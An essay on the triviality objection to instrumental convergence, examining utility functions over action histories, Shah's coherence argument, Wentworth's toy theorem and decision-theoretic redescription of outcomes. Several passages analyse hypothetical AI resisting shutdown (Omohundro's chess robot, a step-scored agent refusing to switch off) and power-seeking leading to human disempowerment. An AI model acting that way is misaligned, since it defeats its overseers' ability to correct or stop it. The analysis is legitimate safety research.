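# Utility functions over action histories and the triviality objection to instrumental convergence

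## Histories, policies and the claim that most goals favour power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous rely on this thesis because, if true, it means people can predict some of a very capable system's behaviour without knowing its final goals. Defenders of the thesis often model such a system as an expected utility maximiser. A utility function gives a number to each possible outcome, and an expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices have the highest probability-weighted average utility, for some utility function.

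Critics of this model raise the triviality objection. If the utility function may depend on the agent's whole record of actions and observations, then every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, whether the agent grabs resources or twitches pointlessly. Calling a system an expected utility maximiser would then rule out no behaviour, so it could not predict power-seeking or anything else. A related mathematical result is that most goals favour power in many simple environments, but this stops being true when goals are spread evenly over complete records of the agent's actions and observations.

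### Actions, observations and histories

The definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical scores for its behaviour. An agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action from a fixed set, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent that responds to it, produces an observation. Usually the agent also receives a numerical score, called a reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call the observation and reward together a "percept". The agent's actions influence the actual state of the world, which underlies the percepts and which the agent never sees directly.

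An action-observation history is the full step-by-step record of what an agent did and what it perceived. An observation history records only what the agent perceived. Much of the dispute over triviality depends on this distinction.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history it could have had so far. (Everitt and Hutter also let the rule pick at random among actions.) Because a policy covers even situations that the agent will never meet, no single run of behaviour can reveal all of it.

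A utility function over histories gives a number to each complete history. In Everitt and Hutter's version the function takes in actions as well as percepts, and their histories run on forever, though short ones will do for most purposes. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is a special case. There the utility of a history is a sum of its rewards in which later rewards count for less:

u(history) = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

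Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a fixed discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1. A utility function over histories need not have this form. It can give a high number to a history solely because the agent pressed a certain button at the fourth step. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of the histories it might produce, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

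State-based utility is narrower because it scores the state of the world at a moment, regardless of the path that led there. A state-based utility function can always be translated into one over histories. Everitt and Hutter do something close to this when they compare an agent's utility function with its designer's. The designer cares about the sequence of states the world passes through, so the designer scores each history by how good those states probably were, given what the agent did and perceived. Translating a history-based function into a state-based one often fails. For example, a function that assigns value to a button press for its own sake has no state-based equivalent unless the world keeps some trace of the press.

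### The switch example

A toy environment, the switch example, helps keep these definitions straight. An agent presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1, at each of three steps. The first press switches a screen off or on. If it is 0 ("off"), the screen stays blank throughout, though the agent's later presses still enter the action-observation history. If it is 1 ("on"), the screen is blank for that step and then displays each later press as the agent makes it. There are no rewards or chance events.

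The agent keeps pressing after "off" because the formalism requires an action at every step, although a real machine without power presses nothing. These continued presses will matter later.

In the table, a dash stands for a blank screen, and each bracket holds one press followed by what the screen then displays.

| Presses | Action-observation history | Observation history | Final screen |
|---|---|---|---|
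| 0, 0, 0 | (0, –) (0, –) (0, –) | – – – | blank |
| 0, 0, 1 | (0, –) (0, –) (1, –) | – – – | blank |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, –) (1, –) (0, –) | – – – | blank |
| 0, 1, 1 | (0, –) (1, –) (1, –) | – – – | blank |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, –) (0, 0) (0, 0) | – 0 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (1, –) (0, 0) (1, 1) | – 0 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1, –) (1, 1) (0, 0) | – 1 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, –) (1, 1) (1, 1) | – 1 1 | 1 |

There are eight action-observation histories, four on each side of the switch. There are only five observation histories, because the four histories that begin with "off" look identical once the presses are removed. There are three final screens: blank, 0 and 1.

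There are far more policies than histories. The agent can find itself in seven situations (one before the first press, two before the second, four before the third), and a policy without randomness picks one button in each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. A single run passes through only three of the seven situations. Each of the eight histories is therefore produced by sixteen policies, and someone who watches one run cannot tell those sixteen apart.

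### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open

The standard reason for modelling an agent as a maximiser of expected utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example about holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The gambles a person will accept therefore reveal how far apart the outcomes are in that person's estimation, as well as their order.

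The theorem places four axioms on the agent's preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that when B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that parts two lotteries have in common make no difference to the choice between them. An agent's preferences over a sufficiently rich set of lotteries meet all four axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes always ranks lotteries by expected utility in the same order as the agent. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

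None of this restricts what an outcome can be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof works for any list of outcomes. The items could be holidays, sums of money or descriptions that include how the agent behaved along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if an act involves lying, one can write the lie into every outcome of the act, so the theory can represent an agent who objects to lying as such. In the switch example, the outcomes could be the three final screens, the five observation histories or the eight action-observation histories. The axioms constrain the agent's preferences over whichever list the modeller picks, but they don't determine which list to pick.

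### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a chess-playing robot. In a talk from March 2008 (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he reasoned that a robot without power plays no more games, so any action that lets people unplug it would score very low by its own values, and it would act to prevent that. It would also want space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these help with almost any goal.

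Expected utility is a premise of Omohundro's argument. He held that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them. In the limit, he concluded, it would behave like the rational agent of economics, with an explicit utility function that it protects from change.

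Omohundro (2016) later reduced the argument to a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it will play none once someone turns it off, then it should try to prevent being turned off. This argument applies only when the goal concerns something that shutdown prevents. In the switch example, an agent that wants the final screen to read 1 must press "on" first, and so must an agent that wants it to read 0. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, since opposite goals require the same means. But an agent that wants only to have pressed 0 three times has no reason to press "on".

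The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He proposed that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He paired this with an orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit, he suggested, since it could always check its count once more if checking had no downside for it.

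Bostrom hedged more than Omohundro did. He disliked the word "drive", and remarked that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so serves most of their aims. His case for self-preservation begins by supposing that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future". He also thought the threat of exploitation gave no strong general reason to remove every incoherence in one's beliefs, since an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers has little to lose from a few. His version therefore relies less on the expected utility theorem than Omohundro's does, but it still needs an agent with goals of the right sort.

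Neither man says much explicitly about power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that later writers made it the umbrella term, since staying alive and holding resources are both ways of being able to get what one wants. The best-known argument from this idea is Joe Carlsmith's, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in six steps. The argument is that by 2070, building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Systems with the goals their makers intend will be much harder to build than systems that lack those goals but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the latter will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, this will scale up to the disempowerment of all humanity, and that would be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports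 the middle steps, which require that useful goals that power would not serve are hard to find, and that a system with the wrong goals is likely to seek power.

Thorstad objects that Bostrom's formulation conflates the claim that power raises the chance of achieving a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Carlsmith's conclusion requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's objection is separate from the triviality objection, but both concern the gap between what is useful for achieving goals and what agents will do.

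### Two claims about utility functions

Two mathematical claims run through this debate, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The existence claim is that every behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a one-sentence argument for it, credited to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that whatever history of behaviour an agent exhibits, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The claim requires only that at least one such function exists, however strange or rare it is.

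The frequency claim is about what share of utility functions favour power. Tarsney takes "most final goals make it rational to pursue something" to mean that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems of this type for environments with certain symmetries. Turner and Tadepalli later wrote, in summary, that where the agent can observe everything, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive.

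Unlike an existence claim, a frequency claim requires a list of outcomes for the utility functions to score and a way of weighting the functions, so that "most" has a meaning. Tarsney requires, among other conditions, that any assignment of utilities to outcomes be as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. If this condition holds for the three final screens of the switch example, and no two screens tie, each screen is equally likely to have the highest utility. Two of the three are reached through "on", so pressing 1 first is the best choice for two thirds of utility functions over final screens.

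The existence claim also holds in this small case. An agent that presses 0 first maximises any utility function over final screens that ranks the blank screen highest. So the two claims can both be true. Proving that some utility function fits a behaviour does not show how common such functions are, whether one in three or one in a billion.

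## Why every policy maximises some utility function over histories

The proof that every policy maximises some utility function over histories is only a few lines long. The version at the centre of this debate comes from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Shah, an AI safety researcher, was answering the argument that a superintelligent agent would catch any exploitable mistake before people could, so it will look to them like an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepted that powerful agents would look like expected utility maximisers, but denied that this implies they are dangerous, since a robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximiser too.

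### Scoring an agent against a policy

Take any policy that never randomises and call it π. Shah's utility function gives one point for each step at which the agent does what π would do there:

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a complete action-observation history is the sum of these points. The history has to include the agent's actions, because observations alone may not show whether the agent did as π prescribes.

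Suppose that in the switch example π presses 0 first and then always repeats its last press. An agent that follows π presses 0, 0, 0 and scores 3. An agent that presses 1, 1, 1 misses the first point but gets the other two, because after a 1, π would press 1 again. An agent that presses 1, 0, 1 scores 0. Only 0, 0, 0 scores 3, so π is optimal.

The result also holds in environments with chance events. If every episode lasts T steps, no history can score more than T, because each step is worth at most one point. An agent that follows π scores exactly T in every history it might produce, because whatever the environment does, the agent takes the action that π prescribes for its history so far. Its expected utility is therefore T, and no other policy can do better, because its expected utility is an average of numbers no greater than T. This argument doesn't depend on the probabilities of the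 chance events, so π would be optimal even for an agent with wildly mistaken beliefs about its environment.

Other policies may tie with π. In the switch example, all sixteen policies that produce the presses 0, 0, 0 score 3.

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a similar result for policies that depend only on the current state of the environment. Their reward is 0 for any action that the policy might take in that state and −1 for any other action. A policy that randomises is also optimal under this reward, but other policies can be optimal too. If the policy presses one button 99% of the time and another button 1% of the time, both presses get a reward of 0, so any mix of the two is optimal.

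Shah gave three examples of agents that fit his construction but that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal. One is a robot that constantly twitches. Another always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". The third deterministically follows a policy that was written by picking a random action for each possible history. Shah saw no particular way to exploit any of them, and he doubted that "exploiting" a twitching robot even means anything, since it hardly seems to have preferences.

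Shah argued that such agents need not be stupid, so considering only intelligent agents does not exclude them. He said a twitching robot could in principle contain an excellent model of how the world works and how to change it, but never use the model to choose its actions. He "wholeheartedly" agreed that nobody would build such a robot. But that is a fact about the people who build agents, so an argument that relies on it is no longer based on intelligence alone.

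The observation itself is older than his essay, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out.

### Episodes that can end early

Shah's construction has a flaw that came to light because he had cited an earlier use of the idea. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, and then training an agent to maximise the rewards that the model outputs. To argue that a suitable reward function exists, the paper lets H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and considers a function that gives the agent a reward every few steps if and only if its history is in H.

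They welcomed the construction because it meant that any intended behaviour is achievable in principle. They also acknowledged that it settles little in practice. The reward model may be too small to represent such a function, need too much data to learn it, or generalise badly, and the trained agent may fail to maximise it anyway. Where chance plays a part, the argument also needs a policy that keeps every possible history inside H, and a non-empty H doesn't guarantee that one exists. Such a policy does exist if H contains exactly the histories that some given policy could produce, because that policy never leaves H.

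A co-author of the 2018 paper replied to Shah that the two constructions differ. In the paper, the agent earns its reward only if its history as a whole belongs to H. Under Shah's rule, an agent that disobeys π once can start collecting points again at the next step. The difference doesn't matter if every episode has the same length, but it can matter a great deal if the agent's actions affect the episode's length.

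The switch example avoids the problem only because the agent keeps pressing buttons after "off". Suppose instead that "off" ends the episode, as cutting the power would. Let π be the same policy as before, which presses 0 first and repeats its last press if it can press again. The table gives three scores for each of the five histories that are still possible. The step score is Shah's. The all-or-nothing score is 1 if the agent has followed π throughout and 0 otherwise. The penalty score subtracts one point for every departure from π.

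| Presses | Points at each step | Step score | All-or-nothing score | Penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (episode ends) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

π is no longer optimal under the step score, even though the score was supposed to fit it. Switching off at once, as π does, earns 1, while disobeying π at the first step and obeying it afterwards earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that maximised this score would refuse to switch itself off in order to collect more points for imitating π. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged for much the same reason, because more time lets it get more of what its utility function counts.

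The all-or-nothing score fixes this problem. An agent that follows π always gets 1, the highest possible score, however long the episode lasts. Daniel Dewey, another AI researcher, had used the same rule in an early draft to show that any agent can be rewritten as a utility maximiser. But after a single departure from π, every continuation is worth 0, so the function gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The penalty score, which adapts Skalse and colleagues' reward to histories, also avoids this problem. An agent that has already strayed still does best by returning to π, and it loses nothing if the episode ends early.

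Shah accepted the correction and said he had been assuming that episodes never end, in which case either construction works. His general claim still holds, since a suitable utility function exists for every policy that doesn't randomise.

The same issue came up when a reader worried that the twitching robot, if it wanted to twitch as much as possible, might seize resources to avoid breaking down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent with that aim would be a threat, but said that his robot has no such aim, since it could be a set of motors wired to a random number generator. Both were right, because a robot that has only ever twitched fits more than one utility function. In one, utility is the number of twitches. In another, it depends only on whether the robot has always followed its policy. Both functions fit everything the robot has done so far, but maximising them would take different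 actions when someone comes to unplug it.

### Limits of the construction

No utility function over action-observation histories can represent a strict preference for randomising. Suppose an agent tosses a mental coin to decide whether to press 0 or 1. Its expected utility is

½ × (expected utility of pressing 0) + ½ × (expected utility of pressing 1),

and an average of two numbers is never greater than the larger of them. If one button is better, the agent should just press it. If neither is, then tossing the coin ties with pressing either button outright. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) puts the general point this way: expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities, so a deterministic optimal policy always exists. An agent for which only the coin toss will do therefore maximises no utility function of this kind. It would be different if the environment had a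 third button that tossed the coin, because pressing it would be an action, which enters the history and can earn points there.

At the other extreme, some utility functions fit every policy at once. If all complete histories have the same utility, every policy is optimal, including those that randomise. This causes a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and these always include a reward of zero everywhere. Martin, in *Lecture6 IRL*, calls constant reward a degenerate solution for this reason. Researchers then have to add a further requirement, for instance that the observed policy should beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

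That requirement rules out constant functions but not Shah's construction, in which the policy gets more utility than every policy that visibly departs from it. A constant reward at each step can still favour some policies over others. If "off" ends the episode, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 for an agent that switches itself off and 3 for one that doesn't.

Even state-based utility excludes little in a world without chance. From a single starting point, a policy that doesn't randomise leads to one final state. If that state has a utility of 1 and every other state has 0, the policy is optimal, but only weakly, since any other policy that reaches the same state does equally well. In the full three-step switch example, the 64 policies that press "off" first all maximise a utility function that favours a blank screen.

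Suppose that at the last step an agent can make the screen show 0, make it show 1, or press a third button that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the agent presses the third button, only utility functions over final screens that value 0 and 1 equally fit its choice. A utility function over action-observation histories can instead give a point for pressing the third button. When outcomes are random, removing actions from the history can therefore turn an empty claim into one that some behaviour would contradict.

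### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer who knows which policies are acceptable cannot always find a Markov reward function that makes exactly those policies optimal. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. The finding therefore does not contradict Shah's result, which concerns utility functions over whole histories.

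Their main example has two states and two actions, and the designer will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two states. An acceptable policy therefore takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, or the reverse. No Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal without also making it optimal to take the same action in both states. If both policies are optimal, then each action is a best choice in each state, so every combination of actions is optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves the general lemma that sets of optimal policies "mix-and-match" optimal actions.

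Abel and colleagues also gave a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but the designer doesn't mind which. A Markov reward cannot express this, because whether a move is good depends on the other moves. To check that they hadn't just picked awkward cases, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets for each data point. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets.

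These results concern sets of policies, whereas Shah's concerns one policy at a time. They also restrict what the reward can depend on. A utility function over action-observation histories can handle the grid by giving 1 to histories in which every move goes the same way. Adding memory also makes the two-state task expressible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that later work did this by constructing a richer state, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which keep track of some of what has happened so far, can express a ranking of this type.

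Memory of the past helps only if a single run contains everything the designer cares about. Suppose that a light comes on, red or green with equal probability, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. The designer wants the agent to have different responses to the two colours, either way round. Each history contains only one colour and one press. Let u(red, 0) be the utility of seeing red and pressing 0, and so on. The two acceptable policies have expected utilities of

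½u(red, 0) + ½u(green, 1) and ½u(red, 1) + ½u(green, 0).

The two unacceptable policies, which press the same button for both colours, have expected utilities built from the same four numbers as those of the acceptable policies, so the two pairs have the same total. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be too. A utility function over action-observation histories can make either acceptable policy uniquely optimal, but no such function can express the designer's wish, which depends on the relation between what the agent does and what it would have done had the light been the other colour.

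### What an agent did and what it would have done

Shah's critics also challenged him on that gap between actual and hypothetical choices. AI Impacts' version of the existence claim concerns only the history an agent has actually produced. If someone watches the agent press 0, 0, 0, a function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven fits what they saw. But they can't use it to infer what the agent would have done after pressing "on", because it gives 0 to every history that starts that way.

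A full policy includes choices in circumstances that never arise, so it might seem harder to fit a utility function to it. In an exchange with Shah, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth called the statement that all behaviour can be rationalised as expected utility maximisation "wildly misleading". He argued that it holds up less well once one specifies what a system would do in every circumstance, which people can often do in practice. Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation is not vacuous if one has this counterfactual behaviour. But he thought his conclusion survived, because the argument he was attacking assumed only that an AI system is intelligent, and he asked how anyone would infer its counterfactual behaviour from that.

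Shah conceded more than he had to. Under the penalty score, following π is strictly optimal in all seven situations of the switch example, including those the agent never reaches. The same holds for any deterministic policy in any environment. So if the utility function is defined over complete action-observation histories, knowing the full policy can't rule out utility maximisation any more than knowing one run can. Shah's concession would be right if counterfactual behaviour included the agent's choices between any two hypothetical lotteries over histories, since those choices could violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But a policy for one environment doesn't include such choices.

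Wentworth's objection needed a limit on what the utility function may score, and he later supplied one in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). He considers a deterministic environment in which the agent always knows the current state, and lets utility depend only on the state at some final time. He proves that some policies are then optimal only for a utility function that values every final state equally.

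In his example, the agent can move from any state to any other at each step, but its policy is to always stay put. In state A, it could go to B but stays, so A must be at least as good as B. It also stays when it is in B, so B must be at least as good as A. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so all states must be equally good. Seeing this requires comparing what the agent does in A with what it would do in B, because in a single run, an agent that starts in A and stays there looks as if it prefers A.

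In a milder version of the switch example, utility depends only on the final screen, and no two screens have equal utility. After "on", the last press alone decides whether the final screen shows 0 or 1, so an optimal agent must make the same last press whatever its second press was. Exactly half of the 128 policies meet this condition. The policy that repeats its previous press fails, because it would end with 0 after one second press and with 1 after the other. If ties are allowed, all 128 policies are optimal for some non-constant utility function over final screens. The 64 that press "off" first are optimal for one that values the blank screen at 1 and both others at 0, and the 64 that press "on" first are optimal for the reverse. The environment is too small for a result as strong as Wentworth's, because the agent gets only one chance to choose between a blank screen and the rest.

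Wentworth says that his theorem depends on restricting rewards to final states. If rewards at earlier steps are free to vary, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial rewards, because each step's reward for doing what the policy does can be large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. He compares this to electric fields. Any field is possible if charges can be placed anywhere, but many conceivable fields are impossible in a region without charges.

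In the discussion below the theorem, a commenter accepted the mathematics but objected that the conclusion depends mostly on the restriction. A utility maximiser from the restricted class might well be frightening, but nobody had shown that a superintelligent system would belong to that class. Wentworth replied that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans, and so strongly affects distant parts of the world, must behave as though it maximised a utility function over things far away. The commenter answered that any system counts as optimising those distant things if they are described strangely enough. Wentworth can avoid this problem by fixing the description in advance, as his theorem does with final states. The theorem then constrains only agents that optimise the states so described, and we need a separate reason to think that a particular AI system does so.

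## How finely outcomes may be told apart

Wentworth's theorem constrains an agent only because he decides beforehand what counts as an outcome. Economists and philosophers had already spent decades arguing about when a person may treat two outcomes as different, using examples such as choices about holidays, cake and broken promises. If people may do so whenever it makes their choices fit the axioms of decision theory, then the axioms rule out no pattern of choices.

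### Maurice's holidays

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who chooses visiting Rome over mountaineering and staying home over visiting Rome, but mountaineering over staying home. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity.

Maurice has an explanation, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells. Staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had just turned down the mountains, but not if he had only turned down Rome. So "home" is really two outcomes, and Maurice ranks four things instead of three:

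home (Rome refused) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountains refused)

This is an ordinary ranking from best to worst, and all three of his choices follow from it. His preferences no longer form a circle, because the home he prefers to Rome and the home he likes less than mountaineering now count as different outcomes.

Unfortunately, the same repair works for any set of choices between pairs of options, however erratic. If we label each option with the alternative it was paired with, Maurice's three options become six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice. We can then give a utility of 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to whatever they rejected. The preferences can't form a circle, because a circle needs outcomes that appear in more than one comparison. Shah's construction, which gives a point for each action that matches the policy, does much the same thing to a sequence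 of actions.

Broome called this the emptiness problem. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) recount in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that others had noticed it earlier because of a puzzle that the economist Allais published in 1953. In the puzzle, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls from an urn, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
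|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. If the outcomes are sums of money, no expected utility maximiser can strictly prefer both of these options to their alternatives. Balls 12–100 give the same prize to both options within each choice, so they cancel out, and both choices depend only on whether 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

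The popular repair is to split zero. Winning nothing on ball 11 in the first choice means having given up a certain fortune, so it comes with regret. If r is the utility of nothing-with-regret, Allais's pair of choices requires only that

0.10u(500) + 0.01r < 0.11u(100) < 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

With u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1, u(500) = 1.2 and r = −2, the three quantities are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, so the choices fit. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with this method "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that if nothing limits how people interpret consequences, the theory is empty as both a description of choice and a standard for it.

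Baccelli and Mongin add that the repair is incomplete. If regret matters, then someone who plays safe and draws one of balls 1–10 should regret missing the 500, and the table of outcomes should show that too. Whether Allais's choices still fit then depends on the relative strength of these regrets. Baccelli and Mongin found that economists' worked-out theories of regret and disappointment could either preserve the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. A redescription that appeals to a feeling is much harder to produce when the feeling has to count everywhere than when it only has to cover the awkward case.

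### Requirements of indifference

Broome answered that rationality limits how finely outcomes may be split, and he offered two ways to state the limit. Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if the difference between them can justify a preference. Under a requirement of indifference, an agent may list as many outcomes as they like, but must be indifferent between any two unless the difference justifies a preference.

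Under either version, transitivity still rules out some preferences. Maurice's ranking of four outcomes implies that he prefers home (Rome refused) to home (mountains refused). If avoiding a cowardly appearance is a good enough reason for this preference, he has done nothing wrong. If it isn't, he should be indifferent between the two, and his preferences are circular again. Broome left open which case applies to Maurice.

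Broome was more interested in how the limit affects moderate Humeanism, a view named after David Hume. It holds that no preference is irrational by itself and that preferences can only be inconsistent with one another. A requirement of indifference would make a single preference irrational by itself, so a moderate Humean can't accept one. But without such a requirement, Broome argued, transitivity no longer restricts choices between things like home and Rome, and the moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of such choices. A meaningful axiom therefore requires a view, which the axioms don't supply, about which things are worth preferring.

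Baccelli and Mongin think that "rational" is ambiguous. In a thin sense, a difference justifies a preference if attributing that preference to the agent makes the agent's choices coherent, which excludes very little. In a thick sense, the preference must itself be appropriate, so in Maurice's case we have to ask whether a grown man should care about looking cowardly to strangers. The thick sense excludes more, but most decision theorists work only with the thin one. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, is harsher and finds the proposed limits either too permissive or unjustified.

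An example from the economist Mark Machina shows the thick version at its best. A mother has a treat that she can give to either of her children, Abigail or Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", she violates the independence axiom, which requires an even chance of two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either one. As the previous section showed, no utility function can represent this strict preference for randomising unless it also scores the toss itself.

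If the coin favours Abigail, Machina's mother gives her the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance. If she cared only about who ends up with the treat, and still preferred a toss to handing it over, she would toss again after every toss.

All of this makes sense if a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given as a favour. Let a fairly won treat be worth 1 to the mother and a favour 0.9, whichever child gets it. Tossing the coin is then worth 1 and choosing a child is worth 0.9, and after the toss she has no reason to repeat it. Fairness is a very good reason to distinguish the two outcomes, so Broome's limit permits the split. Abigail ends up with the same treat either way, so the mother's utility depends on how the treat reached the child. A preference over histories is therefore not inherently suspicious.

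The finer description does cause a technical problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every lottery built from the listed outcomes. One such lottery gives "Abigail wins the treat in a fair toss" with certainty, which is impossible because a toss she is certain to win isn't fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar oddity in Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which includes an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could face more and more of these lotteries as the descriptions of outcomes include more about how they came about.

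### What the agent cares about

The theorem derives an agent's utility function from its preferences, so utility is not an independent quantity that the agent could look up and pursue, like money. The philosopher James Dreier argued in 1996 that the common summary of decision theory as the advice to maximise utility is therefore a misreading. An agent can instead attend to the axioms, and reconsider when some of its preferences break them.

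If Dreier is right, all the guidance comes from the axioms, so unlimited splitting of outcomes is a bigger problem for his view than for most others. An agent that could always satisfy the axioms by relabelling its outcomes would never find anything to correct by consulting them. The instruction to "maximise utility" wouldn't help either, since it only restates the axioms.

Dreier wanted to keep moderate Humeanism, so he looked for a limit that doesn't judge what people care about. For him, it matters only whether Maurice really prefers mountaineering to staying home because he cares how staying home relates to that particular alternative. If he does, his preferences are consistent, even if we find his reason silly. If he simply never noticed that his choices were circular, he is irrational, even if someone cleverer could have invented an excuse for him. Dreier therefore held that an apparent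 violation of the axioms "might be a real violation".

Mamou turns this into a more exact test by asking whether Maurice would prefer home (Rome refused) to mountaineering. If he would, he really does distinguish between two ways of staying at home. He can only imagine this choice, because staying at home when mountaineering is on offer means refusing mountaineering rather than Rome. Mamou then objects to the test with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She therefore distinguishes between two ways of going to Rome, and nothing in her story suggests that she would pass a test about home. Yet her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's.

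Dreier could reply by testing every such pair, but Mamou objects that people would then have to examine a great many impossible choices before anyone called them rational. That seems acceptable, because an agent can still fail a longer test, which is what transitivity needed. Baccelli and Mongin have the more practical worry that, although simple questions work for Maurice, someone facing Allais's urn may not understand the theorist's table of outcomes, let alone recognise their own thinking in it. Baccelli and Mongin still judge Dreier's limit to be the best available, with Broome's as a substitute when the agent's reason is obvious and asking is impractical.

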